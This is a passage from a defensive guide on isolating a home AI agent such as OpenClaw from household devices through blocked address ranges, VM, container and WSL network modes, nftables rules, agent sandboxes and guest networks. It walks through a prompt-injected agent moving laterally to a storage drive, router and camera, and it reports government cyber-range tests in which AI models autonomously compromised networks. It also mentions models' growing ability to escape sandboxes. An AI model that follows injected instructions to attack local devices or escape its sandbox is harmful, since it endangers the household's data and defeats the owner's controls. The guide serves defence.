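Besides the three private IPv4 ranges, the blocked list should include the loopback addresses (127.0.0.0/8 and ::1), the addresses that devices assign themselves (169.254.0.0/16 and fe80::/10), the private IPv6 range (fc00::/7) and any range that a VPN uses. It should also include the household's public IPv4 address, because some routers accept requests to that address from inside the network and pass them to a device with a forwarded port.

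The list also has to include the home's own block of public IPv6 addresses, or the tool can still connect to the storage drive that way. The internet provider may change this block from time to time.

Few owners will want to rewrite a web-fetch tool. They can instead use one that runs in a data centre, or block local addresses with a firewall outside the agent. The firewall checks each packet's destination IP address, so it doesn't matter what name the attacker used or how often the tool looked it up.

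### What macOS and Windows block

macOS 15 added a permission for local-network access. According to Apple's developer technical note *TN3179*, the system shows an alert the first time a program tries to contact a local device, then saves the user's choice. The permission has large exemptions, and whether it applies to an agent depends on how the agent starts.

| How the program runs on a Mac | Does it need permission? |
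|---|---|
| From the Terminal app or over SSH, including programs it starts | No |
| As root, the account with full control of the computer | No |
| As a launchd daemon, a background service that macOS starts for the whole computer | No |
| As a launchd agent, a background program that belongs to one user | Yes |
| As an ordinary app, including its helper programs | Yes |
| As web traffic in Safari or Apple's built-in web view | No |

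"Launchd agent" is Apple's term and has nothing to do with AI. The Eclectic Light Company's *How local network privacy could affect you* (2026) concludes that the exemptions cover most processes that regular users are likely to run. An AI agent that the owner starts from Terminal is normally exempt, and so is every command it runs.

The exemptions do not always work as documented. A developer's post on Apple's forum, *Local Network Privacy not Working as Documented* (2025), describes permission alerts for tests run from Terminal, and some of the tests still failed after the developer allowed access. The Eclectic Light Company also mentions reports that programs can lose the exemption if the user closes Terminal while they are running. These failures aren't reliable protection, because the next update may fix them.

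Where the permission applies, it covers the whole local network, so an owner who allows access for printing also lets the agent contact the storage drive. The permission covers only devices that the Mac reaches directly over Wi-Fi or a cable, not the parents' devices at the other end of a VPN. If the owner moves the Mac to a separate home network, traffic to the storage drive goes through the router and also falls outside the permission, so the router has to block it.

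If the agent runs as an ordinary app, an inventory made by scanning from Terminal may include devices that the agent can't reach. The owner should repeat a few of the checks through the agent and read the results in its log.

Windows does less to restrict ordinary desktop programs. Its built-in firewall blocks most uninvited incoming connections but allows outgoing ones by default, so a shell on a Windows PC can usually contact the storage drive without an alert. Setting the network to "Public" makes the PC harder for other devices to find but doesn't stop its programs from connecting to them. Some apps from the Microsoft Store run in a restricted environment and must declare that they use the home network, but these restrictions don't apply to a typical shell or Python program. Linux normally shows no alert either. On all these systems, the owner can add firewall rules for outgoing traffic,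 but an agent with administrator rights can remove them.

### How a compromise spreads

Lateral movement means spreading from one compromised device to others on the same network. The attacker may get into each new device through a missing or reused password, a login saved on a device they already control, or a flaw the owner hasn't patched.

Suppose a web page has taken control of the agent on the mini PC through prompt injection. With the results in the inventory above, the attack could continue like this:

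| Step | Why it works in the example home | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lists the other devices | The network is flat | On a separate network, the other devices don't answer |
| It opens the storage drive | The mini PC has the password saved | The mini PC has no login for the drive, or one that can only read a single folder |
| It finds a list of household passwords in a shared folder | Someone saved the list as an ordinary file | The passwords are in a password manager that the agent can't open |
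| It logs in to the router and opens a port to the internet | The router accepts logins from any device in the home | The router accepts logins only from the laptop |
| It logs in to the camera and uses a known flaw to install a program there | The camera has the router's password and old software | The camera has its own password and current software |
| The program on the camera looks for a way into the laptop | The camera and the laptop share a network | The laptop's firewall blocks the connection |

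The worst loss can come as early as the second step, because an agent that can write to the shared folders can delete or encrypt the backups without taking over the drive itself.

Once the attacker has a program running on the camera, erasing the mini PC or moving it to a separate network does not remove that program. Few households would notice it, since the camera can go on showing normal video. It is therefore better to isolate the agent before it starts reading web pages and email.

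Blocking one step stops this route but leaves others open. Without the password list, the attacker could still try to get into the camera directly from the mini PC. A separate network is more effective than any one password because it cuts off every local target at once, as long as the VPN to the parents' home is closed too.

The owner can remove the easiest routes while the network is still flat. In the example home, the owner could give the router and the camera different passwords, delete the saved login for the storage drive, move the password list and change the factory password at the parents' home.

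### Known flaws in home devices

The camera step depends on a device with an unpatched flaw, and such devices appear to be common. Bitdefender and the router maker Netgear collected data from about 10.4 million homes between January and September 2026. According to Bitdefender, televisions (22.7%), smart plugs (22.4%) and storage drives (22%) accounted for 67.1% of the vulnerabilities they observed. Flaws already in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities accounted for 99.97% of the observations.

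Mediasat's *TVs, smart plugs and NAS drives account for two-thirds of smart home* (2026) explains that the companies counted every match between a device and a known flaw, so one television can appear many times. Televisions, plugs and storage drives therefore account for two-thirds of the matches, but not necessarily two-thirds of the vulnerable devices. The 1.2 billion matches work out at about 115 per home, or roughly five per device. Televisions made up 10.6% of the devices but 22.7% of the matches.

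Much of this is due to age, because people keep household electronics for five to ten years while makers provide security updates for only two to four. Mediasat adds that storage drives run around the clock and often hold a family's only copy of its photos, which makes them a frequent target for ransomware. In the example home, the storage drive therefore deserves attention before the television, even though both have almost the same share of the observations.

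Updates seem to help. Streaming devices topped the list in 2025 with 25.9% of the observations and then fell out of the leading group, which Mediasat attributes largely to owners installing new software. The two years are not strictly comparable, however, because the sample also changed from the 6.1 million homes covered by Bitdefender's *2025 IoT Security Report* (2025).

Many of the flaws would not give an attacker control. Bitdefender puts the most serious outcomes, such as running the attacker's code or gaining higher privileges, at about 10.3% of the total. That figure may be too low, because the same breakdown lists overflow errors separately, at about 54%, and some of those also let an attacker run code. A count of this kind also makes password problems look rare, because a television can match dozens of known flaws but has only one password.

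The figures also don't show how many households suffered an intrusion, as Help Net Security's *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (2026) notes. The recorded attacks include scans and login attempts that the router stopped. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since Netgear offers a security service called Armor on its routers and Bitdefender supplies the technology behind it.

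Botnets provide better evidence of actual break-ins. ITPro's *2026 in IoT attacks* (2026) reports that authorities in the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected an estimated 3 million devices worldwide. The estimate does not show how many infections began on another device in the same home.

### Can AI models attack a whole network?

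The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how far models get through an attack on several machines without human help. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", the model has to steal data from a protected database inside a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the stages, which include exploring the network, stealing logins and moving from machine to machine. AISI says the range has about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of the network) and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

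Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

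AISI then built harder ranges and in December 2026 published results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. Its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it, and its protections included security software on the machines and encrypted or signed internal traffic. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
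|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in the summer of 2026, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved in every run they finished.

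None of these ranges simulates a home. A company network is built around Windows computers with centrally managed accounts, and the goal in Zero Energy was to recover one administrator's password data. A home has a mix of cameras, televisions and appliances from different makers, and attacking them requires different knowledge. A home also has fewer barriers. Every device in the example home is one step from the mini PC, and the attacker may need only a saved password.

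Some of the reasons for caution about the company results apply less to homes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching for attacks and none of the old equipment found on real networks. Few households have anyone watching either, and many have plenty of old equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but hardly any home is hardened to that standard.

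The attacking models were also set up differently from a hijacked home agent. AISI switched off their safeguards, told them to attack and started them on a computer full of security tools. A home agent usually runs a model with its safeguards on, and the attacker has to get the instruction past them. That protection disappears if a malicious skill gives the attacker remote control of the mini PC, because the attacker can then use a different model, such as one that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that one such model, GLM-5.2, got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older.

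Cost may protect individual households for now. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An attacker choosing victims at random is unlikely to spend that much on each, but a flat home network should take far less work than Zero Energy. If the hijacked agent carries out the attack, its owner pays for the model, and an unexplained bill may be the first sign of a compromise.

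Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy's router was also misconfigured, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services directly. AISI had built the range with a specialist security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. A household setting up its first separate network can easily make a similar mistake, so the owner should keep the inventory and repeat the same checks from the mini PC once the isolation is in place.

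## Choose where the agent runs and set its virtual network

After the inventory, the owner can decide where to run the agent's tools. The usual choices are the household's everyday computer, a container or virtual machine on that computer, a separate computer at home, and a rented server. Each leaves different things within the agent's reach. For example, a virtual machine keeps the agent away from the laptop's documents, but with the usual settings the agent can still open the storage drive at 192.168.1.20.

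### Five places to run an agent

| Place | Files and saved logins | Kernel | Hardware | Home network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer | Shared with the owner | Shared | Shared | Open |
| Container on that computer | Separate, except what the owner passes in | Shared (on Linux) | Shared | Usually open |
| Virtual machine on that computer | Separate, except what the owner passes in | Separate | Shared | Usually open |
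| Separate computer at home | Separate, if it has no other use | Separate | Separate | Open on a flat network |
| Rented server | Separate, if the owner copies nothing private to it | Separate | In a data centre | Closed, unless a VPN links it to the home |

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A program can sometimes escape from a container to the host by exploiting a flaw in the shared kernel or permissions the container should not have. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to reach the host, an attacker inside it also has to break the software that simulates the computer.

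As with a separate network, none of the five places protects an account that the owner connects to the agent.

| Place | Money | Effort | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer | Nothing | Almost none | Someone who reads and approves every command |
| Container | Nothing | Moderate, because safe settings take some knowledge | People who already work with containers |
| Virtual machine | Usually nothing, but it takes several gigabytes of memory and disk space | An evening, then updates for a second operating system | A household with one fairly powerful computer |
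| Separate computer | Nothing for an old laptop, several hundred dollars for a new mini PC | Installation, updates and a network of its own | An agent that runs all day |
| Rented server | A monthly fee | Remote login, updates and closing exposed ports | An agent that needs no home devices |

TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates isolation as medium on a spare computer, high in a virtual machine or a container, and very high on a rented server. A single rating for each option is too coarse for a household. The spare computer gets the lowest rating because it is a physical machine with real credentials on it, but the owner decides which credentials to put there. The container gets the same rating as the virtual machine even though it shares the host's kernel. A rented server has the clear advantage of being outside the home, so the router blocks it like any other outside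 computer.

A VPN can undo that advantage. TechRadar recommends keeping the agent's control interface off the public internet and connecting to it through a VPN such as Tailscale. If the laptop, the storage drive and the server all join the same VPN, and its rules let every device connect to every other, the agent can open the drive from the data centre. The VPN should let the laptop connect to the server but block connections that the server starts.

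The mini PC in the example home is a separate computer, but it would provide the separation described in the table only if the owner removed the saved logins, the photo database and the VPN to the parents' home.

### Microsoft's advice and the objection to it

Microsoft advised in February 2026 that OpenClaw "is not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". For anyone who runs it anyway, Microsoft recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data. It also recommends a recovery plan, because it assumes that an attack will eventually succeed.

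Recovery means treating the machine as disposable. Microsoft recommends reinstalling regularly, and immediately after any odd behavior, because an attacker's only trace may be a small change in the settings. The owner can speed this up by backing up the folder `.openclaw/workspace/`, which holds the agent's working state without its logins. A backup of the whole `.openclaw/` folder also contains tokens and passwords, so it needs as much protection as they do. A working-state backup made after a prompt injection could restore the attacker's instructions, so an older copy from before the agent began reading web pages and email is worth keeping.

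Microsoft wrote this mainly for companies. Fazulyanov, in *Microsoft Says Don't Run OpenClaw on Your Workstation*, calls the advice sound but "wildly impractical" for most users, who are developers on their laptops, small businesses with a Mac mini, or people with only one machine. He proposes ClawMoat, a free program that checks each of the agent's actions and blocks access to certain folders, such as those that hold SSH keys and browser cookies. He is promoting his own project, which is weaker than a virtual machine because it runs on the computer it is supposed to protect and its folder protection covers only the folders listed.

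Many households won't buy a second computer, but they can run the agent in a virtual machine on one they already own, usually with free software. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a virtual machine that the automation software company built for its own staff and that a user can create with one command. OpenClaw runs there under a user account without administrator rights and can't read home folders or other users' temporary files. Plugins and all messaging channels except the web app are off by default, and updates arrive a few days late so that other people can discover a tampered release first.

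In this design, OpenClaw needs access to Docker, the most widely used container software, to put its tools in containers. A program with that access can easily take full control of the virtual machine, a risk UiPath accepts because the laptop's own files are outside it. UiPath's version also sends logs to Microsoft's cloud, and a household would have to set up that logging or remove it. UiPath still lists network traffic monitoring as a future improvement, so a household that copies the design needs its own rules to keep the agent away from home devices.

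An owner who finds even this too much work probably shouldn't give an agent a shell on a computer with family documents. An assistant whose tools run in the provider's data centre can do less, but those tools can't reach the home network.

### Why a virtual machine doesn't close the home network

Suppose the household has no mini PC and the owner installs the agent in a virtual machine on the laptop. The program that runs the virtual machine gives it a simulated network card, and the card's mode determines what the agent can contact. The modes below are from VirtualBox, a free Oracle program. Other virtual-machine programs have similar modes, sometimes under different names.

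Oracle's *Virtual Networking* explains the modes, and Baeldung summarizes most of this in a yes-or-no table. "Guest" is the usual name for the system inside the virtual machine.

| Mode | Guest to laptop | Guest to other home devices | Guest to internet | Home devices to guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT (default) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through forwarded ports |
| Bridged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
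| Host-only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal | No | No | No | No |
| Not attached | No | No | No | No |

NAT is the network mode most likely to mislead an owner. The router's network address translation (NAT) protects the home from unsolicited connections from the internet. VirtualBox's NAT protects the virtual machine from the home network in the same way, but it doesn't stop the agent inside from connecting to the storage drive.

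When the agent opens the drive's shared folders, the guest sends a packet to 192.168.1.20. VirtualBox extracts the packet's data and resends it through the laptop's operating system. The drive receives a connection from 192.168.1.10, the laptop's address, and can't distinguish it from one made by the laptop itself. If a rule on the drive allows connections from that address, it also allows the agent's. The router can't separate the agent's traffic from the owner's either, so any filtering has to happen on the laptop.

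NAT mode also lets the guest reach the laptop itself. Oracle notes that the guest can use the address 10.0.2.2 to reach services that listen only on the host's loopback address. A developer may want this for a test database, but it also gives an agent in the guest access to any loopback service without a password.

In bridged mode, the virtual machine joins the home network as if it had its own cable to the router, and it normally gets its own address, such as 192.168.1.61. It can contact the storage drive, the camera and the television, and they can contact it. VirtualBox exchanges the virtual machine's packets directly with the network card, bypassing the laptop's network software, so ordinary firewall rules on the laptop don't stop them. Over Wi-Fi, VirtualBox replaces the virtual machine's hardware address with the laptop's, so a router rule based on hardware addresses would treat the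 two machines as one.

Host-only mode connects the virtual machine to the laptop and to other virtual machines in the same mode. The agent can't reach the internet, so an agent that uses a model in a data centre won't work unless the owner adds a proxy on the laptop. The agent can still reach services on the laptop that accept connections from other devices. Internal mode allows connections only between virtual machines, and a network card set to "not attached" behaves as if it had no cable. Both settings suit an agent that runs its model inside the virtual machine and works on files the owner has put there.

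A VirtualBox virtual machine can have up to eight network cards, each with its own mode. If one card is host-only but another is bridged, the agent can still reach the home network through the bridged card. The settings window shows only four cards, but `VBoxManage showvminfo NAME` lists them all.

### Firewall rules for the agent on the laptop

The owner wants the agent to reach the internet but no home devices, while the laptop keeps its access to the printer and the storage drive. NAT mode can do this if the owner adds a few firewall rules on the laptop, outside the virtual machine, so that the agent can't delete them.

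The example assumes that the laptop runs Linux with the nftables firewall. VirtualBox sends the guest's traffic from an ordinary program, so the firewall needs a way to recognise that program. The owner creates a separate user account called `agentvm`, without administrator rights, and always starts the virtual machine from it. The rules then apply only to packets from that account:

```
table inet agentvm {
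  chain outgoing {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;

    # 1. Replies on connections that already exist
    meta skuid agentvm ct state established accept

    # 2. Name lookups, to the router only
    meta skuid agentvm ip daddr 192.168.1.1 meta l4proto { tcp, udp } th dport 53 accept

    # 3. Block local addresses, IPv4
    meta skuid agentvm ip daddr { 10.0.0.0/8, 100.64.0.0/10, 127.0.0.0/8, 169.254.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, 203.0.113.25, 224.0.0.0/4, 255.255.255.255 } reject

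    # 4. Block local addresses, IPv6
    meta skuid agentvm ip6 daddr { ::1, fc00::/7, fe80::/10, ff00::/8, 2001:db8:1234:5600::/56 } reject

    # 5. Allow the internet
    meta skuid agentvm accept
  }
}
```

The firewall checks the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first match.

Rule 1 matters if the owner sends commands to the agent through a port that VirtualBox forwards from the laptop. The replies go to 127.0.0.1, and rule 3 would otherwise block them. Rule 1 also lets existing connections continue, so the owner should load the rules before starting the virtual machine.

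Rule 2 lets the agent turn website names into addresses. It opens only port 53 on the router, the port for name lookups, so the router's settings page stays blocked. Many Linux computers send lookups through a local program at 127.0.0.53, in which case rule 2 must use that address. The file `/etc/resolv.conf` shows which address the laptop uses.

Rules 3 and 4 block the same addresses that a safe web-fetch tool refuses, including 100.64.0.0/10, a range that Tailscale and some internet providers use. They also block the group messages that device discovery relies on. Because rule 3 includes loopback, the agent can no longer use 10.0.2.2 to reach services on the laptop. The last entry in rule 4 stands for the home's own block of public IPv6 addresses. The owner can find this block on the router's status page and has to update the entry whenever the block changes.

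Two mistakes in the order have very different effects:

| Order | What the owner notices | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Websites load, the storage drive doesn't | The internet |
| Rule 3 before rule 2 | Websites don't load by name | The internet, but only by numeric address |
| Rule 5 before rules 3 and 4 | Everything works | The internet and every home device |

The first mistake is annoying but safe, unless the owner fixes it by deleting the block. The second gives no warning. Rule 5 matches every packet from the virtual machine, so the firewall never reaches the blocks, even though they still appear in the file. The owner should therefore try to open the storage drive's settings page from inside the virtual machine, over both IPv4 and IPv6, and confirm that both attempts fail. Ping is a poor test because VirtualBox only partly supports its protocol.

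These rules work because VirtualBox sends the guest's traffic through its own connections, like any other program on the laptop. They have no effect in bridged mode. Some other virtual-machine software on Linux, such as libvirt with its default network, has the kernel forward the guest's packets instead. With that software, the owner needs the same order of rules in the firewall's "forward" chain, which handles packets that pass through the computer, and has to identify the guest by its network instead of by user account.

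Windows Firewall can block outgoing connections from a particular program. Block rules normally override allow rules regardless of their order, so the owner has to leave the address used for name lookups out of the blocked range. On a Mac, the firewall in the system settings controls only incoming connections, so filtering outgoing ones requires the built-in packet filter, pf, or a separate program.

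### Container networks

A container's network has modes much like those of a virtual machine. According to Docker's *Networking overview*, a container can make outgoing connections by default. It joins the "default bridge", which works like VirtualBox's NAT mode despite its name, because the host replaces the container's address with its own. A container on the laptop can therefore open the storage drive as soon as it starts.

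| Docker network | What a container can reach |
|---|---|
| Default bridge | The internet and home devices, through the host; other containers on the default bridge |
| `host` | Whatever the host can reach, including its loopback services |
| `macvlan` | Home devices, as one more device on their network |
| A network created with `--internal` | Other containers on that network, and in some setups services on the host |
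| `none` | Nothing outside the container |

Host mode usually fixes connection problems because it removes the network separation between the container and the host. A container on the mini PC can then reach the photo database, which has no password, at 127.0.0.1. On the default bridge, that address refers to the container itself.

On Linux, firewall rules can miss container traffic. The rules in the laptop example don't cover a container on the default bridge, because its packets pass through the laptop instead of coming from a program under the `agentvm` account. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* warns that when the owner publishes a container's port, traffic to and from that container also bypasses the rules of ufw, the firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu. Docker doesn't create any firewall rules for `host` or `macvlan` networks.

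TechRadar recommends putting the owner's rules in a chain called DOCKER-USER, which containers' packets pass through. The rules go in the same order as for the virtual machine: replies and lookups, then local addresses, then the internet. The usual command for adding a rule, `iptables -I`, puts each new rule above the earlier ones, so the owner has to enter them in reverse or give each a position number. DOCKER-USER handles only packets that pass through the laptop to other devices. The ordinary incoming rules handle packets addressed to the laptop itself, so they need a separate blocking rule. Docker assigns IPv6 addresses only if the owner asks for them, in which case the owner needs a second set of rules for IPv6.

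Other settings limit what a hijacked agent can do inside the container. TechRadar suggests running OpenClaw without administrator rights, making the container's system files read-only, and sharing only the folders the agent needs.

### Linux on Windows

Windows users often install agents in WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux in a small virtual machine. Microsoft's documentation says WSL uses network address translation by default, so an agent can usually reach home devices through Windows. It can also connect to a server on Windows through the host's address on the virtual network.

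Microsoft recommends trying a newer mode called mirrored, which copies the Windows computer's network connections into Linux. It adds IPv6, multicast (which device discovery uses) and access to Windows services through 127.0.0.1. Devices on the home network can also connect directly to Linux programs if the firewall is changed to allow it. These features make WSL more convenient but give an agent more to reach, so an owner who runs an agent in WSL should keep the default mode.

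On recent versions of Windows 11, a firewall for virtual machines is on by default and applies to WSL. The owner can use it to block local addresses. Name lookups often need no exception because Windows answers them without a network packet.

The bigger problem with WSL is that it barely separates the agent from Windows. Yale's IT department explains that programs in WSL can reach anything on Windows that the logged-in user can. With the usual settings, a Linux shell can also start Windows programs, and a firewall rule for WSL doesn't apply to them because they connect from Windows. Someone who wants a barrier on a Windows computer should use a full virtual machine without shared folders.

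### Shared folders, clipboards and tools on the host

A virtual machine with no network connection can still change files on the host if the owner has shared a folder with it. The agent writes to that folder through the virtual-machine software without sending network packets, so a firewall can't block the changes.

If that folder is the storage drive's backup folder, mounted on the laptop, the agent can delete the backups too. The laptop's kernel, not the `agentvm` account, sends the packets to the drive, so the rules above let them through. The safest exchange folder is an empty one on the laptop's own disk, which the owner fills with copies.

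Files that come back from the agent also need care, because opening one on the laptop can run code outside the virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists project files that can run code when a developer saves a change, builds a program or opens a folder in an editor. Some of them, called Git hooks, don't appear in the usual list of changes. A household that never writes software can still receive a document containing a macro, or a script with a harmless name.

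A shared clipboard can work in both directions, which would let the agent read a password that the owner copies from a password manager, or replace a copied command just before the owner pastes it. VirtualBox lets the owner turn the shared clipboard off. Docker's agent sandbox lets programs inside it write text to the host's clipboard but not read text from it, and Docker advises checking the contents before pasting.

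Some agents keep some of their tools on the host. Many connect to outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the agent runs in a virtual machine but the owner installs an MCP connector for the smart-home hub on the laptop, the connector passes the agent's requests to the hub from the laptop, so the block on 192.168.1.50 doesn't apply. Docker advises treating such local connectors as trusted parts of the host. The same problem arises when an agent in a virtual machine uses an extension to control the owner's everyday browser, with its saved logins.

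SSH can cross the boundary in a similar way. Many computers run an "SSH agent", a program unrelated to AI that holds the keys for remote logins. Docker's sandbox passes requests to it by default. The private keys stay on the laptop, but a program in the sandbox can use them through the SSH agent to log in to any server that accepts the owner's key and that the network rules let it reach.

A connection to the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, is worse than any of these. If the owner gives an ordinary container access to it, the agent can start a new container with the host's entire disk mounted inside.

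### MicroVMs and agent sandboxes

Several companies now offer sandboxes made for AI agents, and using one saves the owner much of this work. Many use microVMs, which are virtual machines with only the parts that a short-lived task needs. A microVM has its own kernel, as a full virtual machine does, but it starts faster and has fewer simulated devices for an attacker to exploit.

The microVM's separate kernel blocks an attacker's route through the host's operating system, but the microVM still has a network connection, and the rules for that connection determine what it can reach. Microsoft's *Hardening OpenClaw on AKS*, which runs OpenClaw this way in the company's cloud, makes too strong a claim when it says that an attacker who escapes from the container would find it "impossible" to move on to other workloads or the host.

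Docker Sandboxes, the system behind the clipboard and SSH examples, runs each agent in its own microVM and routes its outgoing connections through a proxy on the host. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the proxy blocks every TCP connection by default unless a rule allows the destination. UDP and ICMP, the protocol behind ping, are also blocked. A new sandbox therefore can't open the storage drive or find it by device discovery.

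Before the first run, the owner has to choose one of three presets, which Docker's *Local policy* explains:

- Open allows all outgoing traffic.
- Balanced blocks everything except a list of common services for developers, including the main AI providers.
- Locked Down blocks everything, including the model provider, until the owner adds rules.

The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* suggests starting with Balanced. That is reasonable for a household too, although Docker warns that its list contains broad entries, such as one covering many Google services. Anyone who chooses Open should assume that home devices are reachable. The command `sbx policy check network 192.168.1.20:445` shows whether the current rules would let a sandbox connect to the drive's shared folders.

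File access needs more attention than the network. The command `sbx run` shares the owner's current folder and lets the agent change everything in it. The owner can avoid this by running `sbx create` without a folder name, which gives the agent its own empty workspace. Sandboxes can also share a collection of skills, and Docker's documentation is inconsistent about whether an agent can change that collection by default. Adding `--skills=off` when creating the sandbox removes this uncertainty.

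The proxy also adds the model provider's key to each outgoing request, so the key never enters the sandbox and a hijacked agent can't copy it. The agent can still run up a bill by making requests through the proxy.

Other products have different default network settings. OpenClaw's Docker sandbox gives its containers no network access by default, but this restricts only the tools that run in them. The main OpenClaw program runs outside. *Locked-down defences* describes a setup for running Claude on Linux that, much like the laptop example, blocks private and self-assigned IPv4 addresses and leaves the internet open. Claude does not start if a program the setup needs is missing, which is useful because a sandbox running without its network rules looks the same to the owner as one that has them.

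An earlier version of Docker's sandbox also allowed internet access and blocked private address ranges. The current version blocks everything that isn't on an allowlist, so an owner who upgrades or follows an old guide should check the active rules.

Hosted sandboxes run in a data centre, and developers use them mainly to build their own agents. By default, Modal's sandboxes can connect to any public address and accept no connections from outside, according to its *Networking and security*, while Vercel's have unrestricted internet access. Both can be safe for the home network because they aren't on it, but by default neither stops an agent from sending private data to a stranger.

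| Sandbox | Default internet access | Default access to home devices |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Only destinations that a rule allows | None, unless a rule allows it |
| OpenClaw's Docker sandbox | None | None |
| *Locked-down defences* | Open | Private IPv4 ranges blocked |
| Modal | Any public address | None, because it runs in a data centre |
| Vercel | Open | None, because it runs in a data centre |

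Microsoft is building sandboxes into Windows. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers in June, with two kinds of isolation. One confines a single program to the files and websites that a policy allows. The other runs the agent in a separate Windows session under its own user account, away from the owner's desktop and clipboard. Microsoft also planned to add microVMs, which provide stronger isolation, and cited language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as one reason.

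OpenClaw already uses the new system on Windows and has a companion app for setting it up. This may answer much of Fazulyanov's objection for people with only one computer. But each agent's developer writes its policy, so the Windows label alone doesn't show whether the agent can reach the storage drive. To find out, the owner still has to try opening the drive from inside the sandbox.

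## Put the agent's machine on a separate home network

In the example home, the agent runs directly on the mini PC, so it could delete firewall rules there. Putting the mini PC on a separate network moves the rules to the router. There are several ways to do this, which differ in how much work they take and which direction of traffic they block.

| Option, roughly from least to most effort or cost | Agent opens a connection to a home device | Home device opens a connection to the agent | What it takes |
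|---|---|---|---|
| Guest network | Usually blocked | Usually blocked | A setting on most routers |
| Client isolation | Blocked between Wi-Fi devices, with gaps | The same | A setting on many routers |
| Second router, agent behind it | Allowed | Blocked | A spare router |
| VLAN with firewall rules | Blocked | The owner chooses | Equipment that supports VLANs, and an evening |
| Second router, household behind it | Blocked | Allowed | A spare router, and moving the household's devices to it |
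| Separate internet connection | Blocked, as for any outsider | Only over the internet | A monthly fee |

The direction depends on which device opens the connection. Once it is open, data flows both ways. None of these options limits what the agent can do on the internet.

### Close the ways back to the old network

Moving the mini PC to a separate network does not isolate it if it can rejoin the main one. It may still have a cable to the router, the main Wi-Fi password, or the VPN to the parents' home.

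If the mini PC joins the guest Wi-Fi but its network cable stays plugged in, it is on both the guest network and the main one. GitLab's *Isolating your work laptop from other devices in your home network*, written for the software company's remote staff, warns that home routers don't separate cabled devices from those on Wi-Fi.

If the main network's Wi-Fi password is still saved on the agent's machine, a program with administrator rights can rejoin that network. On most Linux desktops, `nmcli connection show` lists the saved networks and `nmcli connection delete NAME` removes one. If the agent has already been reading web pages and email, someone may have copied the password, so the owner should also change it on the router. The phone, the television and every other device on the main network will then need the new password.

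Isolating the agent also requires removing the VPN from the mini PC. The VPN encrypts traffic before it reaches the router and sends it to the parents' public address, so a router rule that blocks private addresses won't match it.

### Guest network

A guest network has its own name and password on the same router. The router passes guests' traffic to the internet and is supposed to drop anything they send to the main network. For the example home, the setup takes a few minutes:

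1. Turn on the guest network in the router's settings, with WPA2 or WPA3 encryption and a new password.
2. Turn off any option that gives guests access to the local network.
3. Unplug the mini PC's cable, delete its saved Wi-Fi networks and connect it to the guest network.
4. Run `ip addr` on the mini PC. An address such as 192.168.2.60 means that guests have their own address range. An address that begins with 192.168.1 means that they share the household's range and only a filter keeps them apart.
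5. Try to open the storage drive and the router's settings page from the mini PC. Both attempts should fail.

A separate IP address range is a good sign but doesn't prove the networks are isolated, because a router can forward traffic between ranges. GitLab notes that guest networks work differently on different routers and recommends checking the manual.

The block usually works in both directions, so the laptop can't log in to the mini PC either. The owner can instead connect a keyboard and screen to the mini PC, or give the agent tasks through a chat app. Moving the laptop to the guest network briefly also works, but the agent may be able to contact the laptop while it is there.

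Devices on a guest network can often reach each other. In *Why guest devices on Deco can see other guest devices?* (2025), the owner of a TP-Link Deco XE75 Pro found that guest devices couldn't see the main network but could see one another, although an older TP-Link router had kept them apart. Many households have put cameras and smart plugs on the guest network, as commonly advised, and an agent that joins them there can still reach the cameras. The agent should have the guest network to itself, and some routers offer an additional network for smart devices.

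Guests should not be able to open the router's settings page, even if it has a strong password. In January 2026, GCVE (2026), a public catalogue of security flaws, listed a flaw in Netgear's Orbi devices that let anyone on the local network open the web interface as an administrator. Netgear has released a patch, but blocking access to the page keeps an agent from exploiting similar flaws in the future.

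### Client isolation

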